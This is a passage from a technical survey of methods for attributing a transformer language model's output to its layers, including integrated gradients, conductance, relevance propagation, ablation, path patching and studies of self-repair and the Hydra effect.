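| B first, then A | 1 | 1 |
| Both together | 4/3 | 2/3 |

All three paths satisfy completeness. Several proofs single out the straight line using different sets of axioms, one of which requires treating inputs with symmetric roles equally. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The proofs make the straight line a reasonable default, but they don't rule out other paths.

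In a transformer, a straight line from zero embeddings also passes through states the model would never encounter on real text. Normalization divides out overall scale, so shrinking every embedding by the same factor barely changes the first attention sublayer's input. The sublayer's output is nearly full-sized even when the embeddings are at 1% of their normal size. Early in the path, the stream therefore contains very little embedding and a normal-sized attention output. The derivatives from these states still count towards the average.

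### Conductance through a layer

Integrated gradients only scores inputs. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended it to units inside the network with a measure called conductance, the amount of input credit that flows through a unit. Let $y(\lambda)$ be the value of some internal vector when the input is a fraction $\lambda$ of the way from the baseline. The vector's total conductance is

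$$\mathrm{Cond}(y) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial y}\cdot\frac{dy}{d\lambda}\, d\lambda .$$

The first factor covers the paths after the vector, and the second covers everything before it. In our example, layer 1's vector grows steadily from 0 to 2, and the output responds to it until $\lambda$ reaches 2/3. The vector's conductance is 4/3, the same as A's score. Because no layer follows layer 2, the conductance of its vector equals its direct contribution, −1.

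*Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) shows that total conductance is the same as integrated gradients applied to the internal vector, along the path that vector takes as the input moves. Total conductance can therefore be computed without a separate term for every input. Keeping the terms separate shows how much of one token's credit passes through the layer. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) notes that the formula also extends to a sequence of neurons in several layers, which would give the credit for a single path through the network.

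To score a layer, we have to apply conductance to what the layer adds to the residual stream, not to the whole stream. The stream at all positions contains everything the later layers use, so by completeness its total conductance is $f(x) - f(x')$ at every depth. In our example, the total is 2 after both layer 1 and layer 2. These totals can't show that one layer mattered more than another, but how they divide among positions can still be informative.

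### Positional bias, layer by layer

*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) uses conductance in this second way to measure how much each position in a short text matters for predicting the next token. It covers GPT-2, GPT-Neo-2.7B, Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B, with zero embeddings as the baseline.

Some kinds of words tend to appear in certain places, so the researchers moved a ten-word window through each text one word at a time, which put each word they analysed in each of the ten positions once. At every layer, they computed the conductance of the hidden state at each position, scaled the scores to sum to 1, and averaged over words.

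In early layers, the last two positions received about 30% to 40% of the total, compared with 20% if every position counted equally. This share rose with depth in all four models, until the final position received nearly all of it. The first two positions received more in early layers (over 25% in Llama-3 and GPT-Neo) than in later ones. The averaged profiles were almost identical across eight texts and a version with shuffled words (correlations above 0.99).

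Each score applies to a token position at a given layer, and attention may have moved information there from other words. The rise with depth therefore doesn't show that later layers ignore early words.

The end point also follows from the architecture. The unembedding reads only the last position, so after the final layer that position must receive all the credit, whatever the text. Rahimi and colleagues acknowledge this for the final layer. This constraint may also help explain why shuffling the words changed so little. How early the credit moves towards the last position is more informative, because the architecture doesn't determine it.

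They also found that, through most layers, function words such as "the" and "of" had a larger share of their credit in the last two positions than content words did. Content words had a larger share in the first two positions. This fits a model that uses function words mainly for local grammar and content words over longer distances.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also works backward from the logit, but it passes on shares of the logit itself, which it calls relevance. Its conservation rule requires the total to stay the same at every depth. If $R_t^l$ is the relevance of position $t$ after layer $l$, then

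$$\sum_t R_t^0 = \sum_t R_t^1 = \cdots = \sum_t R_t^L = \mathrm{logit} .$$

For a linear step, each output $z_j$ is a sum of contributions $z_i w_{ij}$ plus a learned constant, or bias. LRP divides the output's relevance in proportion to these contributions:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j .$$

The small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. LRP passes relevance through activation functions unchanged. The usual version for transformers treats the attention weights and the normalization scales as constants.

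In practice, this means computing gradient times input with an altered backward pass, which is simpler than writing a special rule for every component. Arras and colleagues give proofs for this approach. For an activation function, the backward pass replaces the true slope with the frozen multiplier $\phi(z)/z$ from the previous section. The resulting derivatives are not the model's true derivatives, but they divide up the logit instead of describing small changes around it.

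Biases are an exception. In our example, layer 2's neuron receives 1 from B, 2 from layer 1 and −2 from its bias, for a total input of 1. Layer 2's output of −1 has a relevance of −1. Dividing this relevance in proportion to the three contributions gives −1 to B, −2 to layer 1 and +2 to the bias. B and layer 1 also have direct relevances of 1 and 2, so both end up with 0. The relevances still add up to the output of 2, but all of it goes to the bias and none to the tokens.

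We could instead ignore the bias and divide layer 2's −1 between B and layer 1 in the ratio 1 to 2. B would then get 2/3 and layer 1 would get 4/3, which matches integrated gradients from zero. So how a method treats one constant can determine whether layer 1 gets most of the credit or none. Arras and colleagues note that LRP's token scores add up to the logit only when the biases are zero.

Holding the attention weights constant gives no credit to the components that set them. A variant called AttnLRP does credit these components. When the model multiplies two numbers, AttnLRP gives half of the relevance to each. Half of a head's relevance therefore goes to the vectors it copied and half to its attention weights. The attention weights' share then passes back through the softmax to the queries and keys.

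Some relevance gets lost at the softmax. Even if every attention score is zero, the softmax produces equal positive weights, so part of its output doesn't depend on the scores. This part absorbs relevance, as a bias does.

The scores can also depend on how a programmer wrote the model. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists LRP among the methods that can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. For example, if a product of three numbers is computed as $(ab)c$, the half-and-half rule gives half of the relevance to $c$ and a quarter each to $a$ and $b$. If the product is computed as $a(bc)$, the rule gives half to $a$ instead.

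LRP gives a relevance score to every neuron and every coordinate of every vector. Summing the scores over the coordinates of a layer's output vector therefore gives a layer score that includes the layer's indirect paths. Summing over the whole stream instead would give the same total at every layer, as with conductance, because of the conservation rule.

| Method | Constant in the backward pass | Scores a layer? |
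|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | Nothing | Yes, at the layer's output vector |
| Hidden token attribution | Nothing | No, only tokens' shares of a hidden vector |
| Integrated gradients | Nothing | No, only input tokens |
| Conductance | Nothing | Yes, at the layer's output vector |
| LRP | Attention weights, normalization scales, neurons' multipliers | Yes |
| AttnLRP | Normalization scales, neurons' multipliers | Yes |

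### Stopping gradients to isolate direct paths

An ordinary derivative combines the effects of every route between two components. Researchers isolate the direct route by inserting stop-gradients, which make the backward pass treat chosen quantities as constants without changing the forward pass.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used stop-gradients to build attribution graphs, which show the steps a model took to reach one output. They first trained a cross-layer transcoder to substitute for the MLPs. It is made of features, units that are mostly inactive and often correspond to something a person can recognize, such as a word's first letter. Each feature reads the stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

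The graph has an edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$, with the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t} ,$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation. The factor $w_{s \to t}$ is the derivative of the target's input with respect to that activation, with stop-gradients on the MLP outputs, the attention weights and the normalization scales. What remains is linear, so $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the paths that run only through residual connections and frozen attention heads. Each feature's input equals the sum of its incoming edges. Influence that passes through another feature appears as a path of several edges.

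"Direct" therefore has a broader meaning here than in direct logit attribution. A direct edge can pass through several attention heads, as long as it doesn't pass through another feature.

In one example, an 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph had three main paths, starting from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each led through features for saying a word's first letter to features for saying "DAG". "National" had very little influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affected where the model attended, which the graph leaves out because it freezes the attention weights.

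These graphs aren't well suited to scoring layers. A cross-layer feature reads at one layer but may write at ten others, and its edges combine the effects of everything it writes. Layer totals therefore depend on whether we credit the layer where the feature reads or the layers where it writes. The substitute also needs correction terms to reproduce the model's exact outputs on a prompt. Ameisen and colleagues warn that even with those terms, it may reach the outputs by different mechanisms than the model uses.

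Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the model's own weight matrices instead of training substitutes for its MLPs. They divide each matrix into many simple pieces, called subcomponents, which together add up to the matrix. Each subcomponent responds to one direction in its input, and its activation $a_c$ measures how strongly that direction is present. The direct attribution from subcomponent $c'$ to subcomponent $c$ is

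$$\mathrm{attr}(c' \to c) = \left(\frac{\partial a_c}{\partial a_{c'}}\right)^{\!*} a_{c'}\, g_{c'} .$$

The star means the backward pass stops at every subcomponent except the source. Without these stops, the derivative would also include indirect effects through other subcomponents. A direct connection can skip several layers through the residual stream. The number $g_{c'}$ estimates how much the source matters on this prompt, so unnecessary subcomponents get little or no credit.

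The model has four layers, numbered 0 to 3. On the prompt "The princess lost her crown", the largest positive attribution to the prediction of "her" after "lost" came from a piece of layer 3's attention output. Tracing this piece back led through layer 3's value matrix at "princess" to the MLP in layer 0, which a direct reading at the last position would miss, and then to the embedding of "princess".

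The queries and keys have subcomponents of their own, so this method can also trace influence on attention. In a prompt with an unclosed angle bracket, attention in layer 1 carried information about the bracket to the position where the model had to close it. The attributions suggest that this information then helped set layer 2 queries for finding an opening bracket. Attribution graphs with frozen attention would not show this connection.

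Stop-gradients don't solve the problem of flat regions. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that their attributions measure local sensitivity, which can be misleading when a softmax is saturated (so close to all-or-nothing that small changes to its inputs hardly affect it). If an attention weight is near 1, the derivative can be close to zero for the components that made it high.

### Sending the target vector down through the layers

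Layer-wise Target Propagation is closer to LRP because it combines paths instead of isolating them. Jantsch and colleagues start with the unembedding vector of the chosen token, the direction in the final stream that raises its logit. They then work out which direction would raise the same logit at each earlier point, and call this the effective target.

Let $t^{(l+1)}$ be the effective target just after layer $l$. Going backward, the method adds the part that passes through the MLP and then the part that passes through attention:

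$$t_{\mathrm{mid}}^{(l)} = t^{(l+1)} + g_{\mathrm{MLP}}^{(l)}\big(t^{(l+1)}\big), \qquad t^{(l)} = t_{\mathrm{mid}}^{(l)} + g_{\mathrm{attn}}^{(l)}\big(t_{\mathrm{mid}}^{(l)}\big) .$$

The functions $g$ linearly approximate how each sublayer passes a target back to its input. To score a vector, we multiply it by the effective target at the point where the model added it. The MLP's output in layer $l$ uses $t^{(l+1)}$, and the attention output uses $t_{\mathrm{mid}}^{(l)}$. Multiplying the embeddings by the target at the bottom of the stack gives token scores. Summing the scores of a layer's heads and neurons gives a layer score, although Jantsch and colleagues rank the heads and neurons individually.

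In the linear example, the target after layer 2 is 1. Layer 2 writes −0.5 times the stream, so the target after layer 1 is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Layer 1 writes 2, so its score is 1, again equal to its path total. Without the $g$ terms, the target would stay at 1 and layer 1 would score 2, as in direct logit attribution.

At the top of the model, only the last position has a target. Each attention step then creates targets at the positions that the heads read from, so a layer can get credit for something it wrote at "Wagner". The calculation takes one forward pass and one backward pass, however many components we score.

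The method still has to choose how to split the target among the inputs to each nonlinear part. In a gated MLP, each neuron multiplies a content number by a gate that controls how much of it gets through, and the method sends half of the target back through the content number and half through the gate. In attention, it sends half back through the copied values and a quarter each through the queries and keys. The weights sum to 1 in each sublayer, which keeps the targets from growing out of control over many layers.

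Jantsch and colleagues varied these weights and found that no single setting worked best. Token scores were best with 50% to 70% of the weight on content, while head and neuron scores were best with only about 20%. The paper uses equal weights as a compromise, so a layer's score depends partly on a setting chosen to work reasonably well across tasks rather than on the model alone.

Approximating the softmax also loses some credit, about 2.3% per layer, and the loss accumulates. Jantsch and colleagues measured the gap between the summed token scores and the logit, relative to the logit's size, and found an average of 0.73, compared with 1.01 for gradient times input. The scores may still rank components well, but they aren't exact shares of the logit.

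If we attribute only one token's logit, we miss layers that help that token by lowering the logits of its rivals, as in direct logit attribution. Each step backward is linear in the target, so we could instead start from the difference between that token's unembedding vector and a rival's.

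## Removing or replacing a layer's output

Ablation makes a large change to a layer's vector and runs the rest of the model to see what happens, whereas a derivative predicts the effect of a tiny change. Ablation needs no rule for dividing credit among the inputs to a nonlinear step, because the later layers compute their outputs from what they receive. However, the researcher has to choose what replaces the vector, and the result depends on that choice.

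### Total, direct and indirect effects

McGrath and colleagues treat the transformer as a causal model whose variables are the sublayers' output vectors. An intervention sets one of these vectors to a chosen value and recomputes everything that depends on it, leaving earlier vectors unchanged.

Let $a$ be the original vector and $\tilde a$ its replacement. Let $m$ stand for everything the later sublayers wrote in the original run, and $\tilde m$ for what they write after the replacement. If $Y$ is the logit as a function of both, the three effects are

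$$\mathrm{TE} = Y(\tilde a, \tilde m) - Y(a, m),$$

$$\mathrm{DE} = Y(\tilde a, m) - Y(a, m),$$

$$\mathrm{IE} = Y(a, \tilde m) - Y(a, m).$$

McGrath and colleagues' printed formula for the indirect effect takes the later vectors from the other prompt, which would also include differences that the replaced layer didn't cause. The version above includes only changes caused by the replacement, as is usual in causal inference.

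For a vector at the last position, the link to direct logit attribution takes two steps. Write $r$ for the sum of the embedding and all earlier outputs. With the final normalization frozen, the logit of token $v$ is

$$Y(a, m) = \Big(r + a + \sum_j m_j\Big)\cdot \tilde u_v .$$

The direct effect changes only $a$, so everything else cancels:

$$\mathrm{DE} = (\tilde a - a)\cdot \tilde u_v .$$

If the replacement is zero, this is $-a \cdot \tilde u_v$, the negative of the layer's direct logit attribution. Any other replacement adds its own contribution, $\tilde a \cdot \tilde u_v$. This is usually small if $\tilde a$ comes from prompts with different answers, because it is then unlikely to raise the original answer's logit much.

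The total effect also includes the later sublayers' changed outputs and a term $N$ for the change in the final normalization's scale:

$$\mathrm{TE} = \mathrm{DE} + \sum_j (\tilde m_j - m_j)\cdot \tilde u_v + N .$$

So we can find out why an ablation and a direct reading disagree by measuring the later sublayers' direct contributions again after the ablation.

### What to put in the vector's place

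Zero ablation removes the vector. Skipping a layer, as Csordás and colleagues did in Llama 3.1, is zero ablation of both its sublayers. Mean ablation replaces the vector with the component's average output over many prompts. Resample ablation uses the component's output on another prompt, and researchers usually try several prompts and average the effects. Noise ablation uses the component's output from a run with random noise added to the input.

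Zero and mean ablation differ most for a component that does much the same thing on every prompt. Suppose a layer adds 5 to the logit of "the" on average, and 6 on a particular prompt. On that prompt, zero ablation lowers the logit by 6, but mean ablation lowers it by only 1 because it keeps the layer's average contribution.

Mean and resample ablation can also disagree. Suppose an early layer writes +1 on half of all prompts and −1 on the other half, and a later layer adds the square of that number to the logit. The later layer always adds 1. Mean ablation replaces the early layer's output with the average, 0, which the layer never produces, so the logit falls by 1. Resample ablation replaces the output with +1 or −1, so the logit doesn't change.

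McGrath and colleagues prefer resample ablation because every replacement is a vector the component actually produces. Components don't usually produce a zero vector, and a model doesn't encounter one in training unless its developers randomly switch off layers.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) places all of these replacements on a single scale, called the dose. For a neuron whose output distinguishes two classes, a dose of +1 leaves the output unchanged, 0 removes the class information, and −1 inverts it. Zero and mean ablation give doses that vary from prompt to prompt, while resample ablation should give the dose of the prompt that supplied the replacement. Two ablations of the same neuron can therefore give different results just because one removed more of the class information.

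The result also depends on the direction of the swap. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses noising, which runs the model on the prompt that produces the behaviour and inserts a component's value from a reference prompt. Denoising runs the model on the reference prompt and inserts the value from the original one. If either of two layers can supply the answer alone, noising one of them doesn't change the answer, but denoising one restores it. If the answer needs both layers, noising either one removes the answer, and denoising only one doesn't restore it.

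### Path patching

Path patching, which Hanna and colleagues used to check their unembedding readings, relies on the fact that each component's input is a sum of earlier outputs. To change only what component B receives from component A, we take B's input before normalization, subtract A's original vector and add the replacement:

$$x_B' = x_B - a + \tilde a .$$

To measure the path from layer A through layer B to the logits, we remove or replace A's output $a$ only in B's input. All other components still read the original $a$. We run B on the altered input and substitute its new output for the original one in the final residual stream, leaving every other vector unchanged. If we instead let the layers after B recompute their outputs, the result covers every path that starts by going from A to B.

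In a nonlinear model, the effects of separate paths may not add up to the total effect. In the earlier example of a head that attends to "Wagner", suppose one early layer supplies both the key that attracts the attention and the vector that the head copies, and the head then adds 2 to the logit. Cutting either connection lowers the logit by 2, so the two path effects sum to 4, but removing the early layer also lowers the logit by only 2.

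### The Hydra study

McGrath and colleagues compared direct readings with ablation at every attention and MLP sublayer of a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts like the one about Honus Wagner and measured the centred logit of the model's top prediction. To ablate a sublayer, they replaced its output at the last position with its outputs on 15 other prompts.

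In most layers and on most prompts, ablating a sublayer had a smaller effect than the direct reading suggested. The researchers had expected the effect to be at least as large, because ablation removes the sublayer's own contribution and may also break later computations. The two measures also correlated poorly except in the late layers.

Ablating early layers had large total effects but direct effects close to zero, as we would expect if these layers mainly supply information to later ones. The effects of ablating very late layers were almost entirely direct, because few layers follow them.

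To explain the gap, the researchers ablated one sublayer at a time and remeasured the direct contributions of all the later ones. In one example, ablating the attention sublayer of layer 18 caused the attention sublayer of layer 20 to contribute much more to the same token. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. The contributions of the other attention sublayers barely changed, but several later MLPs that had been lowering the token's logit now lowered it less.

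For each ablation, they added up these later changes and called the sum the compensatory effect, which is the middle term of the equation for the total effect above. This sum tracked the ablated sublayer's direct effect most closely at layer 23, where compensation explained 92% of the variance in the downstream changes. This figure measures how consistent the response was, not how large. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, it restored about 70% of the lost logit. Removing an attention sublayer with a direct contribution of 2 would therefore lower the logit by only about 0.6.

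Attention contributed more to the compensation after ablations in earlier layers, while at layer 23 almost all of the response came from MLPs reducing their suppression. The 92% is therefore mostly evidence of reduced suppression rather than of other attention heads taking over, although the paper at one point attributes it to the Hydra effect alone.

Earlier researchers suggested that models learn to compensate for a removed layer because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. This model's developers didn't use dropout, so it can't be the cause here. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself may occasionally break components, which would make backup components useful, but they did not test this.

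### Erasure and self-repair

A direct effect can be missing from the total effect for two reasons, which McGrath and colleagues illustrate with a toy model. An earlier layer writes $x$, a later layer writes $f$, and the output is $x + f$. In the normal run, $x$ is 4.

| | Erasure | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|
| What the later layer writes | −x | 0 if x is 4, otherwise 4 |
| Output in the normal run | 0 | 4 |
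| Output with x set to 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Total effect of removing x | 0 | 0 |
| Earlier layer's own contribution | 4 | 4 |
| Paths through the earlier layer | 0 | 4 |

I added the last two rows to show how the two families of attribution handle these cases. With erasure, the cancellation already happens in the normal run. Direct logit attribution misses it, but whole-pathway attribution detects it and agrees with ablation. With self-repair, the later layer does nothing in the normal run, so only an intervention can reveal the backup, and neither family detects it.

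Real responses can combine the two. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, count both as self-repair, which they measure as the total effect minus the direct effect. If a head contributes 1 to a logit and a later neuron that reads the head's output contributes −0.7, removing the head also removes the −0.7. The logit falls by only 0.3, and the measured self-repair is 0.7, although no other component has taken over the head's function. They call this anti-erasure. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues more broadly that apparent self-repair can be the removal of a fixed opposition already present in the intact model.

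*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates the two responses in Pythia-410M by removing ten retrieval heads one at a time. As more retrieval heads were removed, backup heads contributed more. Copy-suppression heads, which lower token logits that earlier components raised, suppressed less and had almost stopped by the tenth removal.

The study also tested a narrower intervention that removed the retrieval heads' vectors only from the inputs of selected later heads. The copy-suppression heads' direct contribution still rose, but the backup heads' did not, and for some of them it fell slightly. The suppression heads seem to read the retrieval heads' output directly, while the backups seem to depend on other changes that a full ablation causes. A path patch limited to the direct connection would have missed the backups.

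### Self-repair of single attention heads

Removing a whole layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of text, so Rushing and Nanda ablated individual attention heads in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama-7B models on ordinary text. They used a million tokens for most models. They used resample ablation and focused on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was rarely complete, so removing them usually still lowered the logit a little. Removing a head in an early layer often lowered the logit by more than the head's direct effect, because later components depended on its output.

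The amount the model restores varies widely between tokens, which the averages don't show. For the same head, the model might restore almost nothing on one token and more than the head's original contribution on another, in which case removing the head improved the prediction. One head in layer 20 of Pythia-410M had substantial direct effects that had no clear relation to the effect of removing it. We therefore can't correct an ablation score by assuming that the model repaired a fixed share of the effect.

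Part of the repair doesn't come from any layer. If $S$ is the final normalization's scale before the ablation and $S'$ its scale afterwards, and no later layer responds, the logit changes by

$$\Delta\mathrm{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\mathrm{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\mathrm{DE} .$$

A head's output often points partly along the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. The normalization then divides by a smaller number, which scales up everything that remains. Suppose the original logit is 10, the direct effect is −0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so a 2% change in scale offsets 38% of the loss.

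For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, the normalization scale moved in the direction that causes repair on 91% of the selected tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another head in that layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head's own contribution was positive. Normalization alone caused this increase, because Pythia runs attention and MLP in parallel, so no sublayer receives the output of a head in the last layer.

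Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism restores about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though elsewhere they describe 30% as its share of all self-repair. They warn against treating the number as precise. They calculate it from the selected tokens and limit each token's percentage to between 0 and 100. Without these steps, the averages reach thousands of percent, because the calculation often divides by a direct effect close to zero.

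The MLPs' share of the repair often comes from a few neurons. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 in the last MLP restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the selected cases. Most of the strongest neurons contributed by erasing less. But the strongest neurons varied between prompts. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens the researchers examined.

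The iterative inference hypothesis may explain self-repair. It holds that each layer reduces the remaining error in the prediction. If one head doesn't do a task, the error remains in the residual stream, and a later head that can do the same task may correct it. Rushing and Nanda found that some heads write less when they receive a copy of their own output, which fits this hypothesis. But induction heads don't seem to have backups, which is evidence against it as a general explanation.

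### Multiple-choice answers in a larger model

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) applied both measures to the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, which has 80 layers of 64 heads each. They studied how it chooses the letter A, B, C or D on multiple-choice questions. To focus on the choice between letters, they measured the correct letter's logit relative to the average logit of the four letters.

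Forty-five components (32 attention heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80% of the positive direct effects. The researchers then patched each component's output from one question into a run on a question with a different answer. They measured how much this raised the model's score for the letter that was correct for the first question.

The total effects matched the direct effects only loosely. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. Lieberum and colleagues had no satisfying explanation, but suggested that later layers might weaken logits that are too strong. They also mentioned the mixing of vectors from two prompts and the frozen normalization as possible causes.

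The difference in baselines can't explain the gap. A component that raises the right letter by 3 relative to the average of the four letters must lower the other three by an average of 1. Patching in its vector from a question with another answer should therefore raise that answer by 3 − (−1) = 4 through the direct path alone. This would make the total effect larger than the direct score, not smaller.

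Conversely, head 18 of layer 24 had a total effect far larger than its direct effect. It moves information from the text of the correct answer to the last position, where later heads use it in their queries to find the matching letter. Its direct effect was large enough to place it among the 45 components but greatly understated its importance.

Patching all 45 components at once recovered most of the model's performance. So the components identified from the direct readings can produce the answer together, although the readings poorly predicted the effect of changing one at a time.

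### When direct and indirect effects nearly cancel

Ablating every component separately can be too expensive. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations, and each would need its own run. Kramár and colleagues study a fast approximation called attribution patching, which multiplies the proposed change by the gradient:

$$\mathrm{TE} \approx (\tilde a - a)\cdot \frac{\partial Y}{\partial a} .$$

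When the replacement is zero, this approximation equals the previous section's gradient score for the layer's output vector, with the sign reversed. It can fail when a softmax is saturated or when a component's direct and indirect effects almost cancel.

In one test on Pythia-12B, attribution patching badly underestimated some neurons, including two whose direct effects were 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects. Suppose a neuron has a direct effect of 12.2 and an indirect effect of −11.2, for a total of 1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total becomes −0.12. Per-vector attribution would rank this neuron far above one whose direct and total effects are both 2, while ablation would rank it below.

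Such extreme ratios were rare, and the median among neurons with any direct effect was 0.77. Kramár and colleagues improve the estimates by repeating the backward pass, each time setting the gradient through one layer to zero, which breaks up the cancellation. They didn't test whole layers, where replacing the output is a larger change and a linear approximation may be less accurate.

### Removing paths by length

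Ablation can also remove a whole class of paths at once. Elhage and colleagues did this to check whether the virtual heads in their two-layer model matter together even if no single one does. These paths through two heads don't exist as separate vectors inside the model, so the researchers ran it several times with the attention weights fixed at their original values:

1. In the first run with fixed weights, each head computes its output from the embeddings alone. The researchers save this output but add nothing to the stream, so the logits contain only the direct path.
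2. In the next run, they add the saved outputs to the stream, so the logits also include paths through one head. The heads compute new outputs from this fuller stream, and the researchers save those.
3. Adding the new outputs in a third run brings in the paths through two heads, which completes the two-layer model.

The fall in loss from one run to the next measures the importance of each path length. This test produced the earlier finding that virtual heads had little effect on the loss. Among paths through one head, those through the second layer mattered most. The runs add shorter paths first, so if a long path and a short one provide the same information, the test attributes the resulting fall in loss to the short one.

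The first-layer head that makes induction possible mainly affects where later heads attend. Because the experiment keeps the attention weights fixed, this effect remains even when the paths through the head's output are removed. The experiment shows that the content written by first-layer heads matters little, but it doesn't show that those heads could be deleted.

### Large weights with little effect

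In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) removed individual connections from a one-layer transformer. The model has no normalization, so multiplying its matrices gives fixed weights between input tokens, internal features and output tokens. They obtained about 331 million of these virtual weights from a model with 2.9 million parameters, partly by replacing the MLP with a more interpretable substitute.

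In one example, the model has to complete the capitalized word "ACETYLCHOLINE" after the token "IN". The direct path from "IN" gives its largest weight to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so this weight can only make predictions worse. The researchers attribute such connections to the model's limited space, which forces many connections to share a few dimensions.

To find out which weights matter, they estimated how much removing each one would change the output probabilities. For a weight $w$ that raises the logit of token $j$, the average change is approximately

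$$\tfrac12\, w^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[s^2\, p_j (1 - p_j)\big] ,$$

where $s$ is the strength of the input and $p_j$ the probability of the token. Adding 0.5 to the logit of a token with a probability of 30% gives a value of about 0.026 nats. The same addition for a token with a probability of one in a million gives a value roughly 200,000 times smaller. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is large but has little effect, because other paths keep that token improbable.

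Removing the 70% of weights with the smallest estimated effects raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. Removing the same share of weights by smallest size instead raised the loss much more. Size was sometimes a good guide, though, as one feature that responds to Chinese text had large weights that clearly helped.

This model is tiny, and the measurements concern individual connections rather than layers, but the formula applies to any model that ends in a softmax. A layer can make a large direct contribution to a token's logit without noticeably affecting the prediction if the token remains very unlikely. A small contribution can also affect the prediction more than its size suggests, if it decides between two likely tokens.

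### Ablation as a standard of truth

Researchers often use ablation to check other attribution methods. McGrath and colleagues mention a proposal to treat it as the gold standard of evidence, and Kramár and colleagues use patching as the ground truth for their approximations. Ablation is useful as a check because it changes the model itself and measures the resulting output, without relying on a convention for sharing credit. It is also the right measure for someone who wants to delete a layer, since it shows the effect of doing so.

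Removing or replacing a layer's output is less suitable for explaining how the intact model produced an answer. Even resample ablation, which uses realistic vectors, combines them in ways that may never occur on real text. If we put a layer's output from a prompt about tennis into a run about Honus Wagner, later layers receive information about both. Rushing and Nanda suspect that some self-repair is a side effect of such unusual states. They recommend freezing the normalization, using path patching or avoiding zero ablation, all of which limit how far the experiment moves the model from its normal state.

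A more basic problem is that repair can hide important components. If two layers can each supply an answer, removing either one has no effect, so both get an ablation score of zero. Rushing and Nanda argue that incomplete repair does less harm when the aim is only to find the main components. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, and they still stand out after losing part of their effect. But ablation can still miss a component when repair is complete or when the component is close to the threshold for inclusion.

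*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for hidden backups by removing components together. It first ablates a known set of important heads, then ablates each remaining head and measures how much its effect has grown. Write $E(M)$ for the loss in performance when we remove a set $M$. For a known set $S$ and a candidate $c$, the growth is

$$\big[E(S \cup \{c\}) - E(S)\big] - E(\{c\}) .$$

Suppose removing either the main head or its backup alone has no effect, but removing both has an effect of 2. Once the main head is removed, the effect of removing the backup grows by 2, while the effect of removing an irrelevant head grows by 0. Measuring each head individually in the intact model can fail to distinguish the backup from the irrelevant head, because both appear to do nothing. On the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, the method recovered the backup heads that earlier researchers had documented.

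A head with a high growth score can take over, but it may not contribute to the normal prediction. Removing the whole set $S$ also changes the model's usual state more than removing one head, so the method depends even more on how the model behaves when damaged.

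## Studies that apply several measures to every layer of a model

When researchers apply several measures to every layer of the same model, any disagreement between the results must come from the measures. Csordás and colleagues did this for the 80 layers of Llama 3.1 70B. Most of their results come from ten random problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. They chose maths because earlier studies had found it especially sensitive to removing layers. They repeated the main measurements on other Llama and Qwen models.

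### Vector length and direction in Llama 3.1 70B

The relative norm of a layer's output vector, averaged over tokens, was fairly steady through the first half of the network. It dropped sharply around the middle, most steeply for attention, and rose again only in the last few layers.

Some decline is expected. At the start of training, every sublayer's output has the same expected length, because normalization gives each one an input of the same size. The stream grows as these outputs accumulate, so each new output is a smaller fraction of it. Training could compensate by enlarging the weights of later layers, but weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, discourages this. However, this would produce a gradual decline rather than a sudden drop halfway through the model.

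The cosine between each layer's vector and the stream changed at about the same depth. It started near zero, was mostly positive for a while, turned mostly negative for the rest of the first half, and was positive again in the second half. Csordás and colleagues interpret this as a switch from erasing features to strengthening them. They caution that the cosine doesn't show whether a layer also writes something new. The cosine between the streams entering neighbouring layers, which resembles the pruning scores described earlier, was very high throughout and much less informative.

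### Skipping a layer

Next, they skipped each layer $s$ in turn, let everything after it recompute, and measured how much the output vector of each later layer $l$ changed:

$$D(s,l) = \frac{\|(h_{l+1}-h_l) - (\bar h_{l+1}-\bar h_l)\|}{\|h_{l+1}-h_l\|} .$$

The bars mark values from the run with the skipped layer. A value of 0 means layer $l$ wrote the same vector as before, and a value of 1 means the change was as long as the original vector. The researchers kept the largest value over all positions and prompts.

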